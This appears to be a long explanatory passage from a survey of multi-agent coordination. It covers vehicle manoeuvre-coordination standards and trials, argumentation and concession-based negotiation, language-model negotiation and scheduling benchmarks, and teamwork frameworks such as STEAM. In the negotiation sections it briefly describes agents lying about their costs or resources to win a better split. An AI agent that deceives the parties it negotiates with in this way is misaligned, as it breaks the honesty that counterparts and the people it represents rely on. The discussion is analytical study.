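| **A counts fast-lane goals three times** | A waits and B passes | A waits and B brakes |
| **A counts every goal once** | A pulls out and B keeps its speed | A pulls out and B brakes |

As at Überlingen, either ranking works if both sides use it, because one car then goes first and the other gives way. If A uses the fast-lane ranking and B counts every goal once, both slow down unnecessarily. If A counts every goal once and B uses the fast-lane ranking, neither gives way and they are on a collision course, although both rank avoiding a collision above everything else. Emergency braking might still prevent a crash.

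The carts at the doorway failed because they had different information. These two cars can agree on every fact and know each other's goals, and still fail because they rank the goals differently. If they compared answers before acting, they would discover the mismatch but still not know which ranking to use. They would have to bargain, or follow a rule that both makers had accepted beforehand.

### A default that doesn't need a common ranking

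ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, is working on such a rule. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) describes four classes of cooperation, in which cars share their current status, share their intentions, seek an agreement, or receive instructions from a vehicle with special authority, such as a police car. The first three roughly match the levels at which A and B share observations, share strategies and settle their conflict.

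In the basic scheme for seeking an agreement, each car regularly broadcasts the path it plans to drive. If two planned paths conflict, local traffic rules determine which car has priority, and the other car must change its plan, for example by slowing down. A car that would prefer a different path, but is blocked by a car with priority, can broadcast the preferred path as a request. The car with priority may make room if it finds the request acceptable.

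This scheme lets each car keep its own ranking of goals. If B has priority and turns down A's request, A has to wait, even if A's software would have ranked the goals differently. A difference in rankings can lead to a refusal, but as long as the cars agree on who has priority, it doesn't make them carry out parts of different plans.

Cars can also attach a "cooperation cost" to a path. The scale runs from −1, for the best path a car could get with the help of others, to 1, for the most it would do to help another car. Each maker has its own formula, so two cars may rate the same path differently. ETSI treats the numbers only as a rough indication of how much a manoeuvre would benefit or burden a car.

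One of ETSI's examples closely resembles the conflict between A and B. An obstacle blocks the right-hand lane, and a car in that lane asks to move over. The approaching car lets it in, because the blocked car would lose a great deal by staying there. In the settlement Damm and colleagues describe, the blocked car has to wait. Both answers are reasonable, so makers who never consulted each other could easily choose different ones.

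The cars may also disagree about whether their plans conflict. A car joining a highway may accept a safety margin of less than one second, while a car already on the highway requires a longer one. ETSI therefore proposes a fallback, typically slowing down, that applies to both cars regardless of priority.

### Agreed lane changes in simulation

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe how two cars can agree on a lane change. The car that wants to change lanes sends a request every tenth of a second for up to one second. If the other car accepts, it sends a response, and the first car confirms. The other car then brakes gently for one second, slowing by about 7 km/h, and holds the new speed. The whole process takes up to eight seconds.

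Like the two generals, the cars can't make their agreement common knowledge if messages can get lost. They don't need common knowledge, because the first car changes lanes only when the gap is large enough. If the second car never received the confirmation and doesn't brake, the first car stays in its lane.

An agreement also depends on how well the cars predict the surrounding traffic. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated a highway where a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane. Negotiations hardly ever failed, but the cars often couldn't carry out what they had agreed.

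| Vehicles per km of lane | How cars predict the traffic | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Assume constant speed | 55% |
| 15 | Use shared plans | 85% |
| 25 | Assume constant speed | 47% |
| 25 | Use shared plans | 79% |

Without shared plans, about half of the agreed lane changes failed, mostly because other vehicles did something unexpected. But the results probably overstate the benefit of sharing plans. In the simulation, cars calculated the future movements of vehicles up to 500 metres ahead with the same models that controlled the traffic. Real cars would receive less accurate plans, and when they receive none, they could make better predictions than assuming that other vehicles keep a constant speed.

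If the traffic changes after the cars have agreed, they may do better to cancel the manoeuvre. In *When Cooperation Should End*, the first car sends a cancellation when it no longer has a reason to change lane, and the second car stops making room. Cancellations halved the average time cars spent on unsuccessful manoeuvres and raised the number of successful lane changes by 5 to 7% in medium to fairly dense traffic. Cars also attempted more lane changes, but many of the extra attempts failed because the reason for changing lane could disappear and return within seconds.

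These agreements still involve only two cars at a time. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) lets a car request space from the second car behind it in the target lane if the nearest one would have to brake too hard. The second car was the partner in 20 to 30% of attempts, and the overall number of successful lane changes rose. But no car could start a manoeuvre within 400 metres of another in progress, so the simulation didn't test what happens when neighbouring agreements interfere with each other.

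### Standards and road trials

SAE, an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards in the United States, published the first edition of its standard for these exchanges, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in 2023. It defines the messages and the basic protocol, but sharing plans is optional. ETSI's standard was still a draft in January 2025, and *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* describes the work at both organisations as ongoing in June 2026. Neither organisation has specified how a car should choose a partner.

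Engineers have begun to test these exchanges with real vehicles. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) used a prototype car that can drive itself on highways under certain conditions. On a proving ground, it received a message from a neighbouring car that wanted to move into its lane, and slowed down to let it in. This is the same kind of conflict as between A and B, except that the approaching car gives way.

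*Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) describes tests at crossings without traffic lights, also on a closed track. A central program coordinated the vehicles and took account of the paths of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Vehicles crossed faster than without cooperation, although negotiation took extra time in the more complicated situations.

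On public roads, automated cars will also meet many vehicles that can't exchange these messages. Such a vehicle could take the gap that B has just opened for A. In ETSI's study, the agreement then ends and the ordinary traffic rules apply again.

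## Agents that negotiate by exchanging offers and reasons

Two cars with different rankings would have to negotiate to settle for themselves who goes first, exchanging proposals, and sometimes reasons, until both accept a settlement. Researchers were working out how programs could do this long before language models existed. *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes agents that attach their reasons to their proposals, using an example with two home-improvement agents and only one nail.

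### A picture, a mirror and one nail

Agent A wants to hang a picture and agent B wants to hang a mirror. Their world models partly overlap.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Has | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
| Knows about the other's things | B has a nail | Nothing |
| Knows how to hang a picture | With a hammer and a nail | No method |
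| Knows how to hang a mirror | With a screw and a screwdriver | With a hammer and a nail |

Both agents know that whoever gives something away no longer has it. Both are willing to hand over things they don't need if the other asks.

If each plans alone, both plans use the nail. B's plan also needs a hammer, which only A has, although the paper doesn't pursue this. If A keeps its hammer and B keeps its nail, nothing gets hung. If one of them gets both, one item goes up and the other agent fails. Yet there are enough materials for both jobs, and the agents find this out in four steps:

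1. A knows only one way to hang a picture, so it needs everything that this method requires, including a nail. B has one. A asks B for the nail and sends this reasoning along with the request.
2. B knows only one way to hang a mirror, and that also takes a nail. If B gave its nail away, it would no longer have one. B refuses and sends A its reasoning.
3. A now looks for another way for B to reach its goal. A has no mirror to hang, so it can spare the screw and the screwdriver. It tells B that these will hold up a mirror and that B can have them.
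4. B finds nothing wrong with this argument and accepts. A gets the nail, B asks for the screw and the screwdriver, and both reach their goals.

B changes its mind because of a planning rule that both agents use. If an agent knows only one way to achieve a goal, it must secure whatever that way requires. The rule committed B to keeping the nail while B knew only one way to hang the mirror. Once A has told it about a second way, B still wants to hang the mirror as much as before, but the rule no longer applies and B's argument for keeping the nail no longer holds.

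Parsons and colleagues worked through this example by hand. They call its planning rules naive, and they had not yet built a program to run it. A can conclude that its screw is spare only because it follows a rule never to intend anything it doesn't believe. With either of two other standard ways of linking beliefs and intentions, A would not have found the offer.

### When one argument attacks another

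B's refusal is a rebuttal, meaning that it contradicts the conclusion of A's argument, which was that B should hand over the nail. A's reply instead undercuts B's argument by contradicting one of the steps that led to its conclusion. A accepts that B wants to hang a mirror and disputes only that B needs the nail to do it.

The rebuttal alone produces a standoff. The two arguments are internally consistent but contradict each other, so B has no logical reason to prefer either and will probably choose the one that serves its own goal. The undercutting argument ends the standoff because B has no answer to it.

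Contradiction between agents is more complicated than in ordinary logic, because under this definition an attack requires an intention. If A believes that the wall is brick and B believes that it is plaster, neither belief attacks the other, since two agents can hold different beliefs without getting in each other's way. Two agents' intentions attack each other if they can't both succeed. In an example from Parsons and colleagues, Carles intends to become prime minister and Simon intends Carles not to. An intention can also attack a belief. If Kate intends Simon to believe that God exists, her intention attacks his belief that God does not exist.

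An agent's response to a proposal depends on the strength of the argument for it. If the agent can't attack any part of the argument, it accepts the proposal. If it finds an objection but the argument is consistent, it looks for another way to meet the proposer's goal. If the argument contradicts itself, the proposer has to make a new proposal.

A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason. In *Argument-based Negotiation among BDI Agents*, Rueda, García and Simari require cooperating agents to say whether they are refusing because they can't help or because helping would clash with their own plans. Suppose agent A asks agent B for a nail. If B has no nail, A should look elsewhere. If B has one but needs it, A first tries to change its own plan. If that fails, A repeats the request, and B then tries to revise its plan.

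### Bargaining by offers alone

Many negotiating programs exchange offers without giving reasons. One textbook method is the monotonic concession protocol, which agents often combine with a strategy named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, traces both names to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, but dates the basic ideas to the 1950s.

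*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a protocol in which two agents begin by making proposals at the same time. In every later round, each agent either concedes, by making a new proposal that is better for the other agent, or repeats its last proposal. They reach an agreement as soon as one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation fails and both get nothing.

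The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. Zeuthen's answer was to compare how much risk of failure each agent can afford:

risk = (value of own proposal − value of the other's proposal) / value of own proposal,

where both values are the agent's own. The agent with the lower risk concedes, by enough that the other has to concede next. If the risks are equal, both concede.

Suppose A and B have to divide 12 units of benefit. A proposes (10, 2), meaning 10 for A and 2 for B, and B proposes (4, 8). A's risk is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 and B's is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75, so A concedes because its risk is lower.

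| A's proposal | B's proposal | A's risk | B's risk | Products of the shares | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (4, 8) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 20 and 32 | A concedes to (7, 5) |
| (7, 5) | (4, 8) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 35 and 32 | B concedes to (6, 6) |
| (7, 5) | (6, 6) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 35 and 36 | A accepts (6, 6) |

Each time an agent concedes, it gives up the fewest whole units that will make the other agent's risk lower than its own. If A had moved only to (8, 4), both risks would have been 0.5 and both agents would have had to concede.

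The economist John Harsanyi later justified the formula. Suppose A thinks that B will reject (10, 2) with probability p. If A insists on it, A can expect (1 − p) × 10 units, compared with a certain 4 from accepting B's proposal. Insisting is better for A as long as p is below 0.6. This threshold is A's risk, the greatest chance of failure at which it still makes sense for A to hold out.

The table also shows that the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes. This is no coincidence. Let A's proposal give the agents a₁ and b₁, and let B's give them a₂ and b₂. A's risk is 1 − a₂/a₁ and B's is 1 − b₁/b₂. The first is no greater than the second exactly when b₁/b₂ ≤ a₂/a₁, and multiplying both sides by a₁ × b₂ gives

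a₁ × b₁ ≤ a₂ × b₂.

As the agents concede, the product rises from 20, for A's first proposal, to 36, the highest possible for any division of 12 units. Any alternative to such a settlement that is better for one agent is worse for the other.

Zeuthen's strategy has a weakness at the last step. Suppose the last proposals are (7, 5) and (5, 7), and nothing in between is possible. The agents' risks are equal, so both should concede. Each then offers what the other wanted, and a coin toss decides between the offers, giving each agent 6 units on average. But if A expects B to concede, A can hold out and get 7. B can reason the same way, and if both hold out, both get nothing. As with the carts at the doorway, each agent's best move depends on what the other is about to do.

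Endriss describes a simpler protocol without this problem. Each agent submits one proposal, the proposal with the higher product wins, and a coin toss settles ties. He still finds the concession protocol worth studying because it resembles the way people negotiate.

A concession is harder to define when three or more agents negotiate. It could be defined as a new proposal that is better for every other agent, for at least one of them, or for the others on average. Endriss compares seven such definitions. If a concession has to be better for only one other agent, the negotiation may never end, because an agent can alternate between two proposals, each better for a different agent.

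Negotiating in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle, each holding its second choice of three items. The agent to its left holds its favourite, and the agent to its right holds its least favourite. No two agents would swap, because one of them would have to trade its second choice for its last. But if each agent passes its item to the right at the same time, all three get their favourites.

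### Why reasons can change plans

In the concession protocol, the possible settlements and their value to each agent stay the same throughout. Offers only determine which settlement the agents choose. A and B could use the protocol to decide who gets the nail and how much the other receives in return, but one of them would still have nothing on the wall.

A could also offer its screw and screwdriver for the nail without explaining why. But B knows no use for them, so it would value this deal no more than failure. The offer becomes attractive only when A explains how to hang a mirror with a screw. B then has another workable joint action to consider, and the agents no longer have to decide which of them must give up its goal.

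The conflict over the nail was therefore one of the "believed" conflicts that Damm and colleagues treat separately, since it depended on something B didn't know. Exchanging reasons helps less when both agents already know all the options. If A and B both know that they have 12 units to divide, explanations can't increase the total, though an argument about fairness might still affect the split.

Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) ran experiments to find out when arguing is worthwhile. Arguing helped more when resources were scarce. This fits the nail example, where A would have had no need to think about screws if B had owned a whole box of nails. Agents with imperfect knowledge did better if they argued than if they didn't, and arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late.

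### Threats, rewards and appeals

An argument can also change what the other agent stands to gain or lose. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) is about agents that pursue their own goals and can't take cooperation for granted. In one example, a robot on Mars asks a second robot to dig for a mineral, and the second refuses. The first might then threaten to break the second's antenna, or promise to help move the second's equipment the next day.

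Before the second robot answers a threat, it has to estimate how credible the threat is and how much the antenna matters. It has to make similar estimates about a promise, since the help would come only after the digging. Kraus and colleagues suggest that agents that meet repeatedly could develop something like a reputation.

Parsons and colleagues list five types of argument from earlier work by Kraus and others: threats, rewards, and appeals to precedent, prevailing practice and self-interest. Some do not suit agents that want to cooperate.

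- Threats suit them least. A robot that shares the mission's goals would damage its own mission by breaking the antenna, so its teammate has little reason to believe the threat. If it did carry out the threat, the team would be worse off than if nobody had argued.
- Rewards are unnecessary if the agents share a single payoff, as the carts do. They help when agents share a goal but pay their own costs. On the four-cell grid, for example, C's owner could compensate S's owner for the extra battery power that S uses if it steps aside.
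- Appeals to precedent or prevailing practice work like conventions. "You went first last time" can settle a tie quickly if both agents remember the last time and agree that taking turns is fair. If they remember different cases, the appeal may only give them something else to argue about.
- Appeals to self-interest suit cooperating agents well, provided they are true. A made one when it pointed out that B could hang its mirror without the nail.

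### Time, disclosure and false reasons

The computing time needed to find an argument depends on the logic the agents use. In full first-order logic, the search may run forever if no argument exists. In ordinary propositional logic, the search always ends, but the problem is NP-complete. If the agents use only rules of the form "if all of these are true, then so is that", the time grows in proportion to the number of statements. Looking for a flaw in another agent's argument takes longer the more steps the argument has.

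An agent that gives reasons also reveals information. B's refusal revealed its goal and its method, and A needed to know both to find an alternative. An agent can keep its reasons to itself, but Parsons and colleagues expect agreement to take longer if it does. Revealing reasons to a stranger can put an agent at a disadvantage. If A had been less helpful, it could have used the knowledge that B badly needed a way to hang its mirror to demand much more than a nail for its screw and screwdriver.

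The agents in the example are also easy to fool because each has a rule to believe whatever the other claims to believe. If A lied about having the screw and the screwdriver, B would give up its nail for nothing. Kraus and colleagues avoid this by having agents evaluate each message before adding it to their beliefs. Such agents are harder to deceive, but they may also reject true claims. If B had doubted that a screw could hold a mirror, the two would have been stuck again.

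Bargaining by offers has the same weakness because the agents need to know each other's values to compare risks. Suppose B falsely claims that its first 4 units only cover its costs. By the claimed values, the split (4, 8) has the highest product, 4 × 4 = 16, so Zeuthen's rule leads A to concede until it accepts that split. The lie raises B's share from 6 to 8.

Negotiation may also fail. A could answer B's refusal only because it happened to have a spare screw and screwdriver. Without them, the two might have exchanged objections until one withdrew. The concession protocol always ends, but it may end without a deal. The agents then need another way to decide, such as a rule about who yields, an outside arbiter or, as with the two cars, a method for choosing which goals to give up.

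### Agreement technologies

Exchanging arguments works only if agents already have other tools in place. Around 2010, a European research programme used the name "agreement technologies" for the tools that software agents need to reach agreements with one another. It covered five areas: shared meanings (semantics), norms, organisations, argumentation and negotiation, and trust.

| Area | What it adds to a settlement | In the picture-and-mirror example |
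|---|---|---|
| Shared meanings | The agents accept the same settlement, not just the same words | "Screw" means the same kind of object to both |
| Norms | The agents know what they may do and what they owe each other | An agent hands over things it doesn't need if asked |
| Organisations | The agents know who may decide, ask or give orders | Two equals, neither of whom can command the other |
| Argumentation and negotiation | The agents can find a settlement that no rule supplies | The dialogue about the nail |
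| Trust | The agents can judge whose claims and promises to rely on | B believes that A has a screw and will hand it over |

Parsons and colleagues focus on the fourth area and make assumptions about the others. They assume that both agents use the same vocabulary, always help when they can, and believe each other. Any of these assumptions might be false for agents from different makers, just as the language models in the signalling game had no shared meaning for "light on" and the crews at Überlingen had no shared rule of precedence.

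Norms and organisations also reduce how much agents have to negotiate. If a norm already obliges A to lend out spare tools, B doesn't have to bargain for them. Trust matters most after the agents have agreed, since B may have to give up the nail before A hands over the screwdriver. Ensuring that A keeps the agreement is a separate problem from reaching it.

### Language models with private calendars

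Language models have much of what the agents of the 1990s lacked. They share a huge vocabulary and can give reasons for almost anything without a formal logic, but these abilities do not guarantee good agreements.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with calendar scheduling. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots, and they have to schedule five meetings, one after another, with three participants each. The calendars already contain errands, some of which the agents can move for a penalty. The agents first exchange messages. Each participant then separately enters the meeting in its own calendar, moving other appointments if necessary. The meeting counts only if all the participants have chosen the same slot and earlier meetings still match across calendars.

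Every task had a solution, and the agents had no reason to compete. The seven models scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings when moving any appointment carried the same penalty, and 77% to 84% when the penalties differed. The teams mixed different models, so each model's result depends partly on its teammates.

The experiment also measured how much of each agent's calendar the others could infer. When costs differed, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little of its calendar, scoring 4.6 compared with 15.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it caused by far the most avoidable disruption, 1.49 cost units per game beyond the best possible schedule, while the other models caused between 0.24 and 0.59. Zou and colleagues point out that an agent that stays silent to protect privacy can deprive its teammates of the cost information they need to share the burden fairly.

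Sharing little information doesn't always lead to more disruption, however. Llama 4 Maverick shared even less than GPT-5.4 Mini, yet it caused less avoidable disruption than any other model in the meetings it managed to schedule. A few well-chosen facts may help more than a long conversation, just as B needed to mention only its mirror and its nail. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) nevertheless lists too little information exchange, along with weak reasoning and mathematics, among the reasons language models are still unreliable at making joint decisions. It also found that discussion gives agents a chance to correct mistakes.

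For comparison, CalBench includes a conventional program in which every participant sends the cost of each of its slots to one agent, which picks the slot with the lowest cost for the group. No agent has to persuade another, but each reveals all its costs to the one that chooses.

### Language models that buy and sell

In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with opposing interests came much closer to always agreeing. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself.

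| | Offers and messages | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |

Messages helped only slightly. The agents knew the formulas for both sides' profits from the start and had only two numbers to settle, so neither could reveal a resource the other didn't know about. The experiment is therefore a good test of bargaining over terms, but it provides little evidence about whether language models can reach a new plan through argument.

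The agreements also included some bad deals. The three weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they were instructed to reject such offers. The middle group did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the three strongest models never did. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in negotiations among five parties, one of which was trying to prevent a deal. Models without a separate reasoning stage often accepted less than their own minimum, which inflated the rate of agreement. A high rate of agreement therefore means little unless the agents also reject bad offers.

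Delay also reduced the models' joint profit. When each further round reduced the value by 10% for both sides, the models kept about 75% of the possible joint profit. An ideal pair of negotiators would have needed 1.25 rounds on average and kept 97.5%. The strongest models found the best contracts but took the most rounds.

How the profit was split depended partly on which company made the model. Against the strongest models from the other two companies, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the profit as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold. But a company that lets its agent bargain can still expect the outcome to depend on how the agent tends to bargain as well as on the merits of the case.

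### Agreeing on a number

Agents can fail to agree even when their preferences don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent preferred one number over another. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop, and all the agents saw all the proposals.

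Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. Most failures were timeouts. Groups of four agreed in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger of the two models tested reached agreement in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller in 15.8%. The larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when it was told that some agents might be malicious, although none were.

Both models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. But large groups also had trouble agreeing in newer experiments. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), open-source models in networks of 36 agents reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%. People in similar experiments reached it between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. Even GPT-5.6 Sol agents failed to reach consensus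 when the network consisted of tightly knit clusters and they couldn't send messages.

In the number game, a convention would have worked better than discussion. If every agent had followed the rule "adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round", they would all have proposed the same number in the second.

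## Teams that must keep to what they agreed

Circumstances may change while agents are carrying out a plan they agreed on, and often only one of them notices at first. If that agent revises its own part without telling the others, they continue with the old plan. Separate settlements have then replaced the agreed one, although each agent is acting sensibly on what it knows.

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), describes how this happened to simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. A company of up to eight attack helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts inspect the battle position ahead. The company then moves forward, attacks and flies home. Each pilot was a separate program with its own plan and some hand-coded instructions about when to inform the others. This worked for two or three pilots on simple missions, but larger teams on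 more complicated missions broke down in ways their programmers hadn't foreseen.

### Helicopters left behind

Tambe lists nine such breakdowns from 1995 and 1996. The table shows five of them, each with its remedy in STEAM, the system Tambe built in response.

| What went wrong | Remedy in STEAM |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. | A member tells the team before it ends a shared task. |
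| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour. | A member tells the team before it ends a shared task. |
| One pilot finished processing its orders first and flew off while the others were still at base. | Nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report. | Members check that someone is still filling each role. |
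| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company didn't conclude that the mission was over. | Members check that someone is still filling each role. |

The programmers first tried adding a special instruction for each breakdown, but they could do so only after seeing the breakdown happen. STEAM instead gives every pilot the same 283 general rules about teamwork. Tambe reused all of them unchanged in a second simulation, in which escort helicopters protect troop transports. A simulated football team could use only 38% of them, partly because its players often failed to recognise what their teammates were doing.

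### A duty to tell the others

STEAM's main rule comes from joint intentions theory, which Cohen and Levesque developed around 1990. They contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs, but they have no common goal, and a driver who turns off doesn't have to explain why to the others. If a driver in a convoy learns that the road ahead is closed, the others need to know.

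In the theory, a member of a team may privately discover that the team's goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters. It can then stop working towards the goal, but it has to make the discovery a mutual belief of the team, which is like common knowledge except that it may be false. The team's commitment ends only when the members reach this mutual belief.

A member therefore can't assume that all its teammates are still working towards the goal, only that any who have stopped are trying to tell the others why.

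Suppose one pilot sees enemy tanks on the company's route home. It broadcasts a message ending the shared flight plan instead of swerving away on its own. The message gives the tanks as the reason and includes their position, so that all the pilots can avoid them together.

This rule directly fixes only two of the nine breakdowns. It couldn't have helped the company whose scout crashed, because the scout could no longer tell anyone. STEAM also records which roles each task needs, so if the only scout is lost, the others can see that the task has become impossible and look for a replacement. Finding one is also a shared task, so a pilot that takes over the role must announce it. If nobody can take over, the company returns to base.

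STEAM applies the same principle at the start of a task. The leader proposes the task, the other members confirm one after another, and work begins once they all have.

### Deciding whether to send a message

A mission contains many shared tasks. Announcing the start and end of each one would take up a lot of radio time and could be dangerous in hostile territory. STEAM therefore compares the drawbacks of sending a message with the expected harm from staying silent.

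Let τ be the probability that the team doesn't already know the news. Let M be the cost of the miscoordination that follows if it doesn't, and let C be the cost of a message. If the pilot stays silent, the team loses M with probability τ and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is τ × M. If the pilot sends a message that is certain to arrive, the team pays C. The pilot therefore sends the message if

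τ × M > C.

The numbers in the table are invented. STEAM itself uses only "low", "medium" and "high".

| News | τ | M | Expected loss from silence | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark reached in clear weather | 10% | 10 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Landmark reached in fog | 60% | 10 | 6 | 2 | Send |
| Tanks on the route | 10% | 100 | 10 | 2 | Send |
| Tanks on the route, enemy listening to the radio | 10% | 100 | 10 | 12 | Stay silent |

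Tambe argues that staying silent doesn't necessarily violate joint intentions theory, because the theory requires mutual belief, not messages. This is reasonable if the other pilots have seen the landmark or the tanks for themselves. But in the last row there is a 10% chance that they haven't. If they haven't, the pilot ends the shared task without their knowledge, which the theory forbids. Under STEAM, the pilot stays silent despite this risk because sending a message would, on average, harm the team more.

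The designer has to supply the costs in the formula. The formula also needs an accurate estimate of τ, which reflects how far the pilots' world models overlap. STEAM assumes that pilots in the same place can see the same things. If a hill hides the tanks from one of them, the pilot that sees the tanks will underestimate τ and may not report them when it should.

### Cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested three versions of a team of four attack helicopters. The balanced team used the formula. The cautious team ignored it and always sent messages. The reckless team sent a message only if miscoordination would be very harmful.

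The teams flew the same mission under six conditions. One was normal, and three gave the pilots less reason to communicate, for example because they could all hear the orders meant for their commander or because sending messages carried a higher penalty. The last two had poor visibility, and one of these also let the pilots stop along the way.

The balanced team completed the mission under all six conditions, sending fewer messages when fewer were needed and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded under all six, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others needed. When the pilots could overhear their commander's orders, they reached the battle position but got stuck there.

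The overhead of sending everything also grew with the size of the team. On the computer Tambe used, the cautious team could not run in real time with more than six attack helicopters, or with more than seven in the transport simulation.

In one transport mission, however, the reckless team sent only one or two messages and did as well as the balanced team, which sent more than it needed to. When Tambe changed the mission so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, only the balanced team coped. A team that rarely communicates can therefore seem efficient if it is tested only on missions where nothing goes wrong.

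The experiments are good evidence for sending messages selectively but weaker evidence for STEAM as a whole, because all three teams used its other rules. Tambe reports whether each team completed its mission, but not success rates over repeated runs.

### Commitments and rules for reconsidering them

A few years earlier, Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* (1993) had reported similar breakdowns in industrial software. Programs kept working towards a goal after one of them had detected that the goal was obsolete. Some dropped a task for something more important without notifying the program that had requested it. Others waited for the results of abandoned tasks.

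Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions* (1993), argues that all coordination ultimately rests on two things. A commitment is a pledge to do something, which lets others plan around it. A convention is a policy for reconsidering commitments. It lists the circumstances in which an agent should think again and says what the agent should then do, including whom it should tell. (This is a different use of the word from the conventions that break ties between equally good plans.)

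An agent that never reconsiders its commitments may waste time on pointless work, but it gets little done if it reconsiders them constantly. Someone who has promised to play cricket tomorrow, for example, should keep the day free, but even a reliable cricketer may reconsider if a new garage announces that its first customer tomorrow will get a Ferrari. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than agents that readily reconsidered them. A more sophisticated policy for when to reconsider becomes more useful when the surroundings change quickly.

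Jennings's own policy for teams, joint responsibility, extends joint intentions theory by committing members to an agreed plan as well as a goal. They can drop the goal for the same reasons as in that theory. They can drop the plan but keep the goal if the plan won't produce the intended result, or if a member can't carry out a step or hasn't carried one out as agreed. A member that notices any reason to drop the goal or the plan must inform the others.

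If only the plan has failed, the team first looks for another plan with the same members, then for one with different members. It gives up the goal only if it finds neither.

### Three programs looking for a fault

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) tests joint responsibility in a simulation based on an electricity network in northern Spain. Three programs work together to find a fault. A monitoring program reads messages from the network and raises the alarm. A diagnosis program looks for the faulty equipment, and a blackout program works out which part of the network has lost power. Meanwhile, the monitoring program keeps checking whether the fault is real and whether the network has changed.

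Jennings compared three groups:

- The responsible group agreed on a joint plan and followed joint responsibility.
- The selfish group agreed on a joint plan in the same way, but a program that discovered a problem simply stopped its own work and told nobody.
- The implicit group had no joint plan. Each program planned for itself but sent the others data that it knew they could use.

The main measure was wasted effort, the number of processing cycles a program kept running after an event made the work pointless. If the fault disappears at cycle 10 and the diagnosis program stops at cycle 15, it has wasted five cycles. The whole job takes 68 cycles if nothing goes wrong.

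*Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999) compares three groups as the chance of a problem ranges from 0 to 100%, with results averaged over 100 runs. The responsible group wasted much less effort than the other two, and the selfish group wasted the most. The differences grew as problems became more likely.

The cleanest comparison is between the selfish and responsible groups, which differed only in whether a program told the others when it stopped. The implicit group also had no joint plan, so its results reflect more than one difference. How the implicit group compared with the responsible group depended on what went wrong.

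| Problem | Implicit group compared with responsible group |
|---|---|
| The fault turns out to be temporary. | Equally good |
| The diagnosis program gets too little data to find the fault. | Worse, and no better than the selfish group |
| The network changes so much that the diagnosis relies on an outdated model. | Equally good |
| The monitoring program stops receiving data. | Worse, and no better than the selfish group |
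| Urgent work delays one of the programs. | Worse, with more time spent waiting |

The implicit group did equally well when the bad news was about the network. The monitoring program had the others listed as needing such data, so it sent the data to them. Each of them then stopped for its own reasons, without any commitment to a joint plan. But when a program could no longer do its part, the others weren't listed to receive that news, because it was about the program itself rather than the network.

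This kind of news is useful when there are delays. If the blackout program will be late, a responsible diagnosis program is notified and can do other work in the meantime. In the implicit group, the diagnosis program sits idle until the result arrives.

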